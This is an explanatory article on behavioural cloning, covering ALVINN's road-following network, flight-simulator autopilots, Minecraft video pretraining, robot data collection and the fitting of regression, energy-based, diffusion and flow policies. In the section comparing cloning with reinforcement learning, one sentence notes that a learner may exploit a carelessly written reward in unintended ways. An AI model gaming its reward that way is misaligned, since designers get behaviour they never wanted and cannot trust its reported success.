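# Behavioural cloning: fitting a neural network to reproduce recorded behaviour

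## What does it mean to copy recorded behaviour into a neural network?

Behavioural cloning makes a machine act as a person, animal or program has acted. An engineer records what the original did in each situation, then adjusts a neural network until it gives roughly the recorded action for each recorded situation. This is the simplest form of imitation learning, which trains machines from examples of behaviour. Engineers have used it to steer cars, move robot arms, play games and train language models. It is useful because nobody has to write down the rules of the task, which people often cannot do even for things they do well. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

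The *demonstrator* is the person, animal or program whose behaviour is recorded. Many papers say "expert", though the method doesn't require expertise. A *demonstration* is one recorded run, stored as a sequence of observations and actions. An *observation* is the input available at one moment, such as a camera image, and an *action* is what the demonstrator does at that moment, such as turning a steering wheel by some angle. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every observation. In behavioural cloning the policy is a neural network, and copying the demonstrator means finding suitable values for the numbers inside it.

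### ALVINN, a network that learned from a driver

Dean Pomerleau, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, built an early and unusually complete example called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network). It steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van carrying a video camera and computers. ALVINN went through several versions from 1988 on, and Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes one small enough to follow number by number.

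The observation is a single camera image, which software shrinks to a grid of 30 by 32 pixels. Each pixel sets the value of one input node, so there are 960 input nodes. Every input node connects to each of 5 hidden nodes, and every hidden node connects to each of 30 output nodes. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that multiplies the value passing along it. A hidden node adds up its 960 weighted inputs and puts the sum through a fixed curve that keeps the result within a limited range. The output nodes do the same with the five hidden values. The network therefore has 960 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 4,950 weights, plus bias terms, which are constants added to each node's sum. These numbers completely determine the policy, so different weights would turn the wheel differently for the same image.

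The 30 output nodes are arranged in a row, and each represents a steering direction. The middle of the row represents straight ahead, and nodes further left or right represent sharper turns. To get a steering command, the software finds the most active node and takes the centre of mass of the hill of activity around it. The command can therefore fall between two nodes, which gives finer steering than 30 fixed positions would allow.

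During training, each image also needs a target: the 30 output values that the network ought to have produced. The obvious target would be a 1 at the node nearest to the driver's steering direction and a 0 everywhere else. Pomerleau used a bell-shaped curve instead. A node at distance d from the driver's direction, counted in nodes, has the target value

x = e^(−d²/10)

where the 10, which sets the width of the bell, came from experiment. If the driver's direction falls halfway between two nodes, both have a target of 0.98, the next ones out 0.80, and those beyond them 0.54, 0.29 and 0.13, falling towards zero. The reason for the bell is that two images of a road that differ by a slight shift call for slightly different steering. With bell-shaped targets, they also call for slightly different outputs. With a single 1 among zeros, the target would jump from one node to its neighbour at some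 point, and the network would have to reproduce that jump on the strength of a tiny difference between images. Pomerleau read the bell as a probability distribution over the correct direction, which is right up to scale (the 30 values add up to about 5.6 rather than 1).

The *loss* is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets. Training uses a standard procedure called back-propagation to calculate how the loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

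A person drove the van along the test road at about 4 miles an hour while an on-board computer trained the network. In each cycle, the computer took a camera image, recorded where the driver was steering, added the pair to a buffer of training scenes, and adjusted the weights. If it had trained on the latest image alone, a long run of near-identical images labelled "straight ahead" would have made the network lose what it had learned about curves and steer straight everywhere. Pomerleau therefore kept 200 scenes in the buffer and ran one round of back-propagation over all of them in each cycle.

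In each cycle, 15 new scenes replaced 15 old ones. Ten of the old scenes were those with the lowest error, typically more of the same straight road. The other five were chosen at random to keep the driver's mistakes from gradually filling the buffer. Drivers occasionally steer wrongly for a moment, and a scene with a wrong label keeps a high error because the network cannot fit it. If only the lowest-error scenes were replaced, the mislabelled ones would never be removed.

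Training the network took about 50 cycles, or roughly five minutes. That works out to about 50 camera images and a third of a mile of driving in total.

After training, the person let go of the wheel and the network steered. A *rollout* is a run in which the trained network acts for itself, so its actions affect what it observes next. ALVINN processed 25 images a second and drove at up to 20 miles an hour, the fastest the van's hydraulic drive allowed. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt access road, a paved bicycle path, a suburban street and a lined two-lane highway. Each drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or it reached a difficult intersection. The networks also handled stretches of road that were not in their training data. A task's *horizon* is the number of steps in it. Driving half a mile at 20 miles an hour takes 90 seconds, so at 25 images a second the horizon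 is about 2,250 steering decisions. Pomerleau did not report how often a person had to take over, so we know that the method could work on these roads but not how reliably.

No programmer had told the network what a road looks like. When Pomerleau inspected the weights after training on the highway, he found that the hidden nodes had become detectors for the yellow centre line and the white line at the right edge. On single-lane roads, they responded to road edges and road-shaped patches instead. A network could also learn to depend on an unreliable cue. Pomerleau's 1990 paper *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network trained on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, because it had come to rely on the position of the ditch, which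 was now on the left.

### What a good driver never shows

Pomerleau saw the main weakness of the method before he had trained a network on a human driver. The first ALVINN, described in *ALVINN* (1988), was trained on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, for which a program could calculate the correct steering. The network had 1,217 input, 29 hidden and 46 output nodes. Generating the pictures was slow, taking about six hours of computing, and networks trained on artificial roads often did poorly on real ones. The natural next step was to train on real images recorded while a person drove. But Pomerleau warned in the same paper that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, and that the network would also need examples of getting back to the road centre after a mistake.

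A skilled driver keeps the van in the middle of the road, so every recorded image shows the road from there. The network will eventually drift half a metre to one side, where the image is unlike any in the recording, and the recording has no example of how to steer back. A network could therefore match the driver closely on every recorded image and still have no reliable way to correct its drift.

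Pomerleau generated the missing scenes in software instead of asking the driver to swerve on purpose to record them. In the 1991 version, the software makes 14 shifted copies of each camera image, 7 to the left and 7 to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, so the van appears up to 1.75 metres from its real position. To preserve perspective, the software moves pixels near the bottom of the image, which show the road just in front of the van, further than pixels near the top. The original and its 14 copies are the 15 new scenes added to the buffer in each cycle.

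A shifted image with the driver's original steering direction would teach the wrong lesson, namely to carry on parallel to the road from wherever the van happens to be. So the label has to change as well. The 1990 paper sets out the rule. It takes the point that the driver was steering towards, a fixed distance ahead, and calculates the steering that would bring the displaced van to that same point. Suppose the driver is going straight and the point lies 7 metres ahead, the distance Pomerleau had used for the artificial roads of 1988. If the shifted image puts the van one metre too far to the right, the arc that reaches the point is a left turn with a radius of 25 metres. The network then trains on that turn as if a driver had made it. (In 1990 Pomerleau drew the shifts at random, up to 1.25 metres either way, and also rotated the images by up to 6 degrees. The fixed steps came a year later.)

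ALVINN therefore did not learn only by copying the driver. Of every 15 scenes that entered the buffer, one had a label from the driver and the other 14 had labels from a geometric formula. This was possible because, in road-following, the right correction can be calculated once the displacement is known. Nobody has a comparable formula for a robot hand that has let a cup slip. Pomerleau wrote that the shifted images removed the problem, which is plausible given how well the van drove, but neither paper reports a run without them, so the size of their contribution is unknown.

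According to *Physical AI*, a network with low error on the demonstrations can still fail when it acts, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations its own actions lead to.

### Copying compared with learning from reward

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents behavioural cloning as a short algorithm. It splits all demonstrations into single pairs of observation and action, starts from arbitrary weights, then repeatedly draws small batches of pairs and adjusts the weights to lower the loss between predicted and recorded actions. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that trains a network to label photographs. The basic procedure treats each pair as a separate example and does not represent how one action leads to the next observation.

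Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of recorded behaviour. The designer writes the reward, a formula that scores how well things are going, and the machine tries actions and shifts towards those that raise its total score. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues note in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) that a good reward is hard to write, that a learner may exploit a careless one in ways the designer never wanted, and that trial and error can be costly or dangerous. A van trained this way would have had to leave the road many times to learn that doing so lowers its score.

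Inverse reinforcement learning falls between behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning. Like behavioural cloning, it starts from demonstrations, but it uses them to infer a reward that would explain the behaviour, and then trains a policy to maximise that reward. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that is given example routes and must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy might reproduce a right turn at a particular junction but have no example to follow at a junction the demonstrator never visited. A method that infers the reward might learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which applies anywhere in the city. However, many different rewards fit the same behaviour equally well, so the demonstrations alone are not enough to identify the right one. Behavioural cloning avoids this problem because it does not infer a reward.

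### Early history and the name

The method is older than ALVINN. In the 1960s a favourite test for learning machines was a pole hinged to a cart, which a controller must keep upright by pushing the cart left or right. Donaldson, and then Widrow and Smith, had machines learn the task by imitation. Stanford's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* dates the Widrow and Smith paper, "Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems", to 1964. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College outline Widrow's approach, in which an Adaline, a single artificial neuron with adjustable weights, received the positions and speeds of the cart and pole while a working controller balanced them, and learned to produce the appropriate force. In 1969 Chambers and Michie used a human balancer instead, and a table in place of the neuron. Michie recalled in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* (1995) that their program, BOXES,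 sorted situations into boxes, added up the person's decisions in each box, and applied the push chosen more often. The name behavioural cloning comes from work that Michie and colleagues published in 1990, again on pole-balancing. According to Bain and Sammut's *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (2001), researchers built such "clones" by recording a skilled operator and running a program over the log to extract rules linking situations to actions. The clones were lists of readable rules rather than neural networks. The group was interested in skills that people have but cannot put into words, which UNSW's *Behavioural Cloning*, a page from Sammut's university, calls "subcognitive". By 1992 they had moved on from poles to pilots in a flight simulator.

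## How is behaviour recorded and turned into variables?

Before fitting a network, an engineer has to choose which quantities to log, how often to log them, how much of the past to include in each observation, and how to store the actions. *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992) describes these choices in detail for a flight simulator. The study fitted decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no tests on the variables, but the recording problems are the same for neural networks because they also depend entirely on what the log contains.

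### The flight log

Sammut and colleagues modified a simulator of a Cessna light aircraft so that it wrote a line to a file whenever the pilot moved the stick (a computer mouse) or changed the thrust or flaps. Three people each flew 30 times, following the same plan: take off, climb to 2,000 feet, fly out, turn back, line up with the runway and land. Each flight produced up to 1,000 of these events, for a total of about 90,000. The researchers had started with 20 volunteers but found that many flights from a few pilots were more useful.

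Each event had 20 variables. Fifteen described the aircraft: whether it was on the ground, had stalled or had exceeded its g-force limit; its three orientation angles and their rates of change; its airspeed and climb rate; its position relative to the runway in three dimensions; and its fuel. The other five were control settings, including the rudder, which nobody used. An event did not include earlier events, so the rates of change were its only information about the recent past.

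The format of a number can matter. Compass headings of 359 and 1 degree are almost the same direction, but a tree that compares numbers treats them as far apart. The researchers therefore rewrote headings to run from −180 to 180, which moved the jump in values from due north, the direction of take-off, to due south.

The stick data needed more preparation. To bank the aircraft, a pilot pushes the stick to one side and soon centres it again, and the log recorded every position on the way out and back. These small in-between values would have outnumbered the deliberate ones, so a filter kept only the points where the stick was steady or had reached the end of a movement.

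### Reaction time and differences between pilots

People take about a second to respond to something sudden, so a log that pairs each action with the instrument readings at that instant matches it to the wrong situation. Sammut and colleagues had the simulator keep its recent states in memory and store each action with an earlier state. They went back 40 simulator cycles (2 to 3 seconds) for one pilot and 20 cycles (1 to 1.5 seconds) for the other two. The finished autopilot then had to delay its commands by the same amount.

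The lag was an estimate, because nobody can tell from a log what a pilot was responding to. Pilots also anticipate events and prepare their responses in advance. Isaac and Sammut later found in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* that correcting for both reaction time and anticipation improved their autopilot.

The researchers built a separate autopilot for each pilot. One pilot kept the aircraft level by adjusting the throttle, while the other two used the elevator, which tilts the nose up or down, so a combined log would have contained two different responses to the same situation. They also divided each flight into seven stages and fitted one tree per stage for each of the four controls in use, or 28 trees per pilot. According to Bain and Sammut, hand-written code decided when to move from one stage to the next, so the autopilot did not learn the order of the stages from the recording.

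### Categories or continuous numbers

The tree-building program could output only categories, so the researchers divided each control's settings into ranges, based on how often the pilot used each setting. For one pilot's descent to the runway, any thrust above 40% counted as full and any thrust below 10% as idle. Ranges that are too wide make the control crude. The program also did not take the order of settings into account, so it treated 30% and 35% thrust as no more alike than 0% and 100%.

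Categories have an advantage when several actions are good, because a policy can give each its own probability. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used categories for the video game Minecraft in OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* project. They stored each key as pressed or not pressed, and the mouse's movement along each axis as one of 11 ranges. The ranges are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones, because dragging an item across a menu takes more precision than looking around.

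Keys that players press together are harder to store. Suppose half of the players in some situation go forward and attack, and the other half go left and drop what they are holding. A network that decides on each key separately can do no better than press each of the four keys half the time, so it would produce one of the two human combinations only once in eight tries. Making every combination its own category solves this, but 20 keys and 121 mouse movements give about 127 million combinations. Baker and colleagues ruled out useless combinations, such as forward with back, and made mouse direction a separate choice. That left 3³ × 10 × 2⁴ × 2 + 1 = 8,641 categories (the paper prints 8,461, apparently a slip).

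Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) needed one network to play many games. In *Pixels to Play*, their network picks one part of the action at a time instead of choosing a whole action from a long list. Each pick depends on the parts already picked, so the network has to run several times for every moment of play.

Robot arms move smoothly, so continuous numbers are a natural way to represent their movements. Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues (2026) store arm and hand movements as continuous numbers, rescaled to a common range, in *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation*, a study by the robotics company Mimic and the carmaker BMW.

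### How often to log, and how much history to include

The flight simulator recorded nothing while the pilot left the controls alone, whereas Baker and colleagues logged the player's actions 20 times a second, including the 35% of moments when the player did nothing. Their early networks, trained on this data, were often idle more than 95% of the time. Deleting idle moments from the training data helped, and deleting only runs of three or more worked slightly better than deleting them all. Some pauses are deliberate, such as when a player waits for something in the game to finish, so deleting them can also remove part of the skill.

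A single image does not show what happened a few seconds ago, so the Minecraft network took in stretches of 128 images, or 6.4 seconds of play, and could use stored results from earlier stretches. But giving a network its past actions can make it play worse. Players hold keys down for many frames, so the network can predict the next action well just by repeating the last. Yue and colleagues' network scored well on recordings but played badly until they hid its past actions. However, hiding past actions can also remove information a network needs. In a racing game, players may shift into gear at any point in the countdown. Without a record of whether it has already shifted, a network cannot learn that the shift becomes more likely as the countdown runs.

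The recording also has to match what the network will receive in use. Yue and colleagues compressed their training videos to save space, but the network saw uncompressed images when it played, and different software shrank the images for training and for play. The mismatch was large enough that the researchers had to vary the compression at random during training and use the same software to shrink all the images.

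### Recording robots and people today

The most direct way to record a robot task is to have a person steer the robot through it with hand controls, which engineers call teleoperation. A computer logs the robot's state and the camera images. The robot's next movement, recorded for example as a set of joint angles, is the action the network learns to predict. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains that these recordings suit the robot's body well because the robot made the movements. They are expensive because every hour takes both a robot and a person. Operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy, and Potter believes only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

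In the BMW study, Chisari and colleagues collected 295.8 hours of work on 31 car-manufacturing tasks, such as routing cables and fitting control units into brackets. Operators guided robots for 218.9 of those hours, in 40,098 recordings of about 20 seconds each. Each robot had one fixed camera and one on each wrist.

Making such recordings takes much longer than their running time. A vendor's guide, Robotics Center's *Why Real Robot Data Beats Simulation*, estimates that an operator makes 20 to 35 demonstrations an hour in tabletop tasks, at a station that costs $15,000 to $35,000. At that rate, 40,098 recordings would take between 1,100 and 2,000 hours, though factory tasks may go faster or slower.

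The remaining 76.8 hours of the BMW data came from people who did the work with their own hands, wearing gloves with wrist cameras and a camera on the torso. Recording people this way is cheaper, and it covered 11 tasks that the robot recordings did not. But a video of a hand contains no robot commands, so Chisari and colleagues used this footage only to train the part of their model that predicts how a scene will change.

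Other companies rely on wearables for most of their data. Generalist, a robotics company, announced in April 2026 that it had trained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours of activity from people wearing low-cost devices, plus about one hour of robot data for each task. Five months earlier, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* had reported 270,000 hours. The company says that teleoperation produces slower and less fluid movements because of delays, poor visibility and the lack of force feedback. It has an interest in saying so, but Potter's account is consistent with the claim. There is also some evidence from a direct comparison. UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, reports that its system did 41% better when it learned from 30 minutes of human video per task than when it learned from teleoperation recordings that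 took the same time to collect.

People are now paid to do this recording. The Chinese journalist 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("Ten yuan an hour, and she sells herself to the robots"), describes a sewing worker who gets an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a head camera during her normal shift. One platform pays a base rate of 20 yuan per hour of valid video, but renting a camera costs 19 to 39 yuan a day, so the first hour or two of a day's recording may only cover the rent. The data sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour. The retailer JD plans to collect 10 million hours in two years. In the United States, Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, reports on a start-up that pays gig workers to film physical tasks and whose customers include three leading AI laboratories.

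Workers do not always know what the cameras are for. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), a woman who packs aprons in an Indian textile factory said it was the third time she had worn a camera and that nobody had explained why.

### Inferring actions from video

The internet has far more video of people doing things than anyone could pay to record, but almost none of it includes a record of the actions they took. A Minecraft video, for example, shows the player's screen but not which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues filled in the missing actions with a second network, called an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action at each moment from the video frames before and after it.

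Researchers paid people $20 an hour to play Minecraft while software logged every key press and mouse movement. They used 1,962 hours of this play, which cost around $40,000, to train a network to infer players' actions from video. They also gathered about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web and filtered out segments with logos, other game modes and similar clutter, which left about 70,000 hours. The network labelled these videos with predicted actions, and the researchers trained the policy on the labelled videos by ordinary behavioural cloning.

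The approach works because inferring a past action is much easier than choosing the next one. If the inventory opens in the next image, the player must have pressed the inventory key. A policy has to predict that key press from earlier images alone, which depends on inferring the player's intention. The second network labels 128 images at a time, and the researchers kept only the labels for the middle 64, which have at least 32 images on either side. On recordings not used in training, the network labelled 90.6% of key presses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement.

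The labels did not need to be perfect. In a smaller test, Baker and colleagues trained several versions of the labelling network on different amounts of logged play and cloned a policy from each version's labels. Policies learned to craft items only if the labelling network was trained on at least 10 hours of play, and they did not improve when it was trained on more than around 100 hours, or about $2,000 worth. Each result came from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

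Baker and colleagues credit Torabi, Warnell and Stone with combining an inverse dynamics model and behavioural cloning in 2018. In that version, the labelling network learned from the clone's own attempts, so it could not learn to label anything the clone had not yet managed to do. Training the network on recordings of people paid to play removed this limit.

Yue and colleagues used the same method for a range of games and measured how much the inferred labels helped. A network trained on a tenth of their logged play soon began to memorise it. Its best perplexity on unseen recordings was 1.40, where 1 would mean complete certainty in the right action. Adding public videos with inferred actions lowered this to 1.08, close to the result with all of the logged play, though a gap remained. The test measured how well the network predicted recorded actions, not how well it played the games.

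Robotics researchers often use a variant of this method, because videos of human hands have no key presses to recover. In the variant, the second network learns its own code for the change between one image and the next. The policy learns to predict these codes, and a later training step maps them to motor commands.

### What a recording leaves out

A log records the action the demonstrator took, but not the options they considered and rejected. If a pilot banks left, the log does not show whether going straight on would have been nearly as good or would have caused a crash. Both cases look the same in the data, so a small error by the network counts the same in both.

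The demonstrator may also use information that the sensors miss. Sammut and colleagues advised their pilots to keep an aiming point on the runway in view during the descent, but none of the 20 recorded variables represented it. They accepted this criticism as fair and hoped that the other variables would compensate. Video from a head camera also misses information, such as how hard a hand grips an object. When the cause of an action is missing from the data, a network may learn to rely on something that merely tends to accompany the action.

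Careful pilots, like ALVINN's driver, gave few examples of recovering from mistakes, and Sammut and colleagues concluded that "good pilots are bad". The flight they chose to illustrate their autopilot came from the data of a pilot who kept having to correct his course, and his corrections were useful examples. The flight study had no formula like Pomerleau's for producing such examples, so it depended on pilots' real mistakes.

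## How are the weights fitted to the recording?

Once a recording consists of observations paired with actions, fitting the network is a search for weights that make the loss small. The most general loss comes from probability. After each recorded observation, the policy gives some probability to every possible action, and good weights give a high probability to the action the demonstrator took. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, write the standard objective as the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. For N recorded pairs it is

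L(w) = −(1/N) × [log π(a₁ | o₁) + log π(a₂ | o₂) + … + log π(a_N | o_N)]

where w stands for all the weights and π(a | o) is the probability of action a after observation o. A recorded action with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many good predictions.

When actions are numbers, such as steering angles, engineers often use the mean squared error instead, which is the average of (predicted action − recorded action)². If the recorded actions scatter around the network's prediction in a bell curve of fixed width s, the negative log-probability of an action is its squared error divided by 2s², plus a constant, so the same weights minimise both. In practice, assuming a single bell curve and assuming a fixed width both cause problems.

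### Gradient descent with one weight

Take a policy with a single weight w. Its observation x is a van's offset from the middle of the road, negative to the left and positive to the right, and its action is the steering w × x. The recording has three pairs: (−1, 0.5), (0, 0) and (1, −0.5). The driver always steers back towards the middle by half the offset, so the right answer is w = −0.5. A computer can find it without seeing the pattern. The mean squared error is

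L(w) = ⅓ × [(−w − 0.5)² + 0² + (w − (−0.5))²] = ⅔ × (w + 0.5)²

At w = 0 the loss is 0.167. Its slope, the rate at which the loss changes as w increases, is 4/3 × (w + 0.5), or 0.667 at w = 0. The slope is positive, so lowering w reduces the loss. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times a chosen step size from w. With a step size of 0.1, w moves from 0 to −0.067 and the loss falls to 0.125. The slope is now smaller, so the second step is shorter and takes w to −0.124. Every step removes about 13% of the remaining distance to −0.5, so w reaches −0.38 after ten steps and −0.4996 after fifty.

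The step size must not be too large. At 1.5, w would alternate between 0 and −1 forever, and at any larger size it would land further away each time.

### Back-propagation

A larger network has a slope for every weight, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. An engineer could estimate each slope by changing one weight slightly and running the network again, but a network with ten million weights would need ten million runs for a single step. Back-propagation calculates all the slopes from one run forwards and one backwards. It relies on the chain rule of calculus. If a weight affects a hidden node at one rate, and that node affects the output at another, the weight affects the output at the product of the two rates.

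Adding a hidden node to the example shows how this works. The hidden value is h = u × x and the steering is v × h, so the network now has two weights, u and v. They start at u = 1 and v = 0.5, and the training pair is (1, −0.5).

- Forwards, h is 1 and the steering is 0.5. The recorded steering is −0.5, so the network is off by 1.
- Backwards, the squared error changes at twice the error, which is 2 for each unit of steering. The steering changes by h = 1 for each unit of v, so the slope for v is 2 × 1 = 2.
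- The steering changes by v = 0.5 for each unit of h, and h changes by x = 1 for each unit of u. The slope for u is therefore 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.

With a step size of 0.1, v becomes 0.3 and u becomes 0.9. The steering drops from 0.5 to 0.27, closer to the driver's. In a network with many layers, the backward run repeats this process from the output to the first layer, reusing the values stored during the forward run. Computing each step from a small random batch of pairs speeds up training, because many rough steps make faster progress than a few exact ones.

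### What changes with millions of weights

The two-weight network has no unique best setting. Any u and v whose product is −0.5 will fit, such as 1 and −0.5 or −2 and 0.25. That does no harm, because all of these settings give the same steering everywhere. The trouble starts with settings that agree on the recording and disagree elsewhere. Suppose a more flexible network can produce

steering = −0.5x + c × x(x − 1)(x + 1)

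The second term is zero at −1, 0 and 1, so the loss is zero for every value of c. At an offset of 0.5, which the recording does not include, the driver would presumably have steered −0.25. With c = 2 the network steers −1, four times as hard, and with c = −2 it steers +0.5, away from the middle of the road.

A network with millions of weights can overfit, which means fitting accidents of the recording, such as a driver's twitch, that will not recur. To detect overfitting, engineers keep some demonstrations out of training and measure the loss on them too. When the loss keeps falling on the training data but rises on the held-out data, further training is mostly memorisation. It is best to hold out entire demonstrations, because neighbouring video frames are almost identical and a network that has memorised the action for one can predict the action for the next.

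Held-out demonstrations cover only situations the demonstrator reached, so researchers also run rollouts. Success rates can vary a lot within one training run. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) saved their networks at regular intervals while training them to hang up a tool in simulation. With one network design, the best saved version succeeded in 95% of tests, while the last ten averaged 73%.

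### When demonstrators do different things

Now put an obstacle in the middle of the road. Half of the recorded drivers swerve left (−1) and half swerve right (+1), all from the same observation. If the network answers with steering a, its average squared error is

½ × (a + 1)² + ½ × (a − 1)² = a² + 1

The squared error is lowest at a = 0, which steers straight into the obstacle. Swerving left, as half of the drivers did, has a loss of 2, twice the loss of hitting the obstacle. In general, the squared error is lowest at the average of the recorded actions. If 70% of the drivers had gone left, the action with the lowest loss would have been −0.4. More data or a larger network would not help, because the average would still minimise this loss.

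Researchers call such data multimodal because the distribution of actions has several peaks. Datres and colleagues explain that the peaks can come from personal style, equally good choices, or something the demonstrator knew that the observation leaves out. They built four simulated navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 valid routes. Each policy received one image and had to output the complete path. A network fitted by plain regression, which produces one fixed output for each observation, followed the average route on all four tasks and never succeeded.

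Sometimes the simplest remedy is to add the missing information to the observation. For example, a command such as "turn left" tells a driving network which way to go at a junction (Machado and Antonelo, 2026, *Diffusion-2BC*). But somebody has to supply these commands, and without them the policy needs some way to represent several valid actions at once.

### Bins, mixtures and hidden codes

Sorting actions into bins, as the Minecraft project did, lets the policy represent two different actions for the same situation. Suppose the recorded steering is −1 half the time and +1 the other half. With 21 steering bins, the negative log-probability is lowest when the bins containing −1 and +1 each get a probability of one half and the others get zero, so the policy never picks the middle bin. ALVINN's row of steering nodes could show two separate peaks for the same reason. To recover the precision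 lost by binning, the Behavior Transformer first picks a rough category and then refines the action within it.

A mixture keeps actions continuous. The network outputs several bell curves, each with its own centre, width and share of the probability. Two bells of width 0.1, centred on −1 and +1, give each recorded swerve a probability density of about 2.0. The best single bell, centred on 0 with a width of 1, gives each swerve a density of only 0.24. Minimising the negative log-probability therefore separates the bells. The engineer has to choose the number of bells beforehand, which is difficult when nobody knows how many strategies a recording contains.

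Other policies use a hidden code. During training, one part of the network compresses the recorded action into a few numbers, the code, and another part reconstructs the action from the observation and the code. When the policy acts, there is no recorded action to compress, so it draws the code at random. A penalty in the loss keeps the training codes similar to the random ones. Datres and colleagues proved that the penalty also limits the information the code holds about the action to at most a constant divided by the penalty's strength. If the penalty is too strong, the code cannot distinguish left from right, and the policy goes back to averaging. They calculate that the default strength in ACT, a widely used robot policy, is probably high enough to cause this.

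### Energy-based policies

Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, had the network score actions instead of producing them. It takes an observation and a candidate action and returns a number called the energy, which should be low for actions the demonstrator might take. To act, the policy searches for the action with the lowest energy. In the swerve example the energy would have two valleys, at −1 and +1, with a ridge between them. *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* (2022) sets out how this energy becomes a probability:

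π(a | o) = e^(−E(o, a)) / Z(o)

Z(o) is the total of e^(−E) over all possible actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. When actions are continuous and have many dimensions, nobody can calculate that total exactly. Training uses a sample of counter-examples instead, and lowers the loss

−log [ e^(−E(recorded)) / (e^(−E(recorded)) + sum of e^(−E) over the counter-examples) ]

If the recorded action has energy 0 and three counter-examples each have energy 2, the fraction is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. Raising the energy of each counter-example to 5 reduces the loss to 0.02.

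The estimate of Z is the weak point, because a few random counter-examples can miss the actions that matter. Chi and colleagues found that the training loss of such a policy fell smoothly, but the policy got no better at recovering even the training actions. Its success in rollouts fluctuated throughout training, which made it hard to know which version to keep.

### Diffusion policies, step by step

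Chi and colleagues' Diffusion Policy uses a method from image generators. The network learns to remove noise from actions, and the policy generates an action by starting with pure noise and denoising it.

A training step begins with a recorded observation and the short sequence of actions that followed it. The computer picks one of 100 noise levels at random and adds random noise of that strength to the actions. The network receives the observation, the noisy actions and the noise level, and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error between the predicted noise and the added noise. Back-propagation then adjusts the weights as before.

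When the policy acts, it draws a sequence of random numbers in place of actions and improves it repeatedly:

new actions = α × (old actions − γ × predicted noise + fresh noise)

A fixed schedule sets α, γ and the amount of fresh noise at each level, and the actions that remain after the last level go to the robot. The network needs 100 noise levels for training, but a shortcut lets it produce actions in 10 passes, which took 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The robot carries out part of the sequence before the policy receives a new observation. If the policy drew each action separately, the robot might keep switching between going left and going right.

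The policy avoids the obstacle even though the loss is still a squared error, because the network averages only over the recorded actions that could have produced the noisy value it is given. Suppose that value is 0.3. With noise of strength 2, either swerve could have produced it almost equally well, and the best guess at the original action is 0.07. With noise of strength 0.5, +1 is a much more likely origin than −1, and the best guess is 0.83. At strength 0.2 it is 1.00. (The formula is tanh(0.3/s²), where s is the strength.) The early passes therefore stay near the average, and the later ones move to whichever side the value is on. A different random start could have ended at −1.

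Diffusion also avoids the difficulty with Z. Chi and colleagues show that the predicted noise approximates the slope of the energy with respect to the action. Z is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the slope and the network never has to estimate it.

Flow policies are closely related. For a random starting value z and a recorded action a, training picks a point on the straight line between them, t × a + (1 − t) × z, with t between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the direction from z to a. To act, the policy draws a z and follows the predicted directions in a few steps. Jia, An and colleagues (2026) note in *MARS Policy* that this loss also averages over directions, and that the random start makes different actions possible. In the swerve example, positive starts end at +1 and negative starts at −1. A start at exactly 0 would stay there, producing an action that hits the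 obstacle.

Starts close to 0 also cause a problem. A network usually turns similar inputs into similar outputs, but here two almost identical starts must lead to opposite swerves. Datres and colleagues proved that a policy must either change very sharply between them or send some starts to invalid actions in between. On their tasks with 2 and 4 routes, a flow policy made the sharp change and succeeded at least 99% of the time. With 16 routes it found nearly all of them, but its success rates were only 47% and 41%, because many paths fell between two valid ones.

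### Why do diffusion and flow policies help?

Chi and colleagues tested Diffusion Policy on 15 tasks and reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods. In one task, policies trained on 136 demonstrations controlled a real robot that had to push a T-shaped block onto a target. Diffusion Policy succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 20% for the best mixture policy and 0% for the best energy-based policy. In a simulated version, where the block could be approached from the left or the right, Diffusion Policy used each side about equally often and stuck to one side in each attempt. Chi and colleagues listed this ability to represent several strategies among the method's key advantages, and it became the usual explanation for the method's success.

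In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) dispute that explanation. Earlier comparisons had often compared diffusion policies that used modern networks with regression policies that used older ones. Pan and colleagues compared flow and regression using the same networks on 28 common benchmarks. Flow was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need high precision, such as fitting a part into place. The choice of network usually mattered more than the choice between flow and regression.

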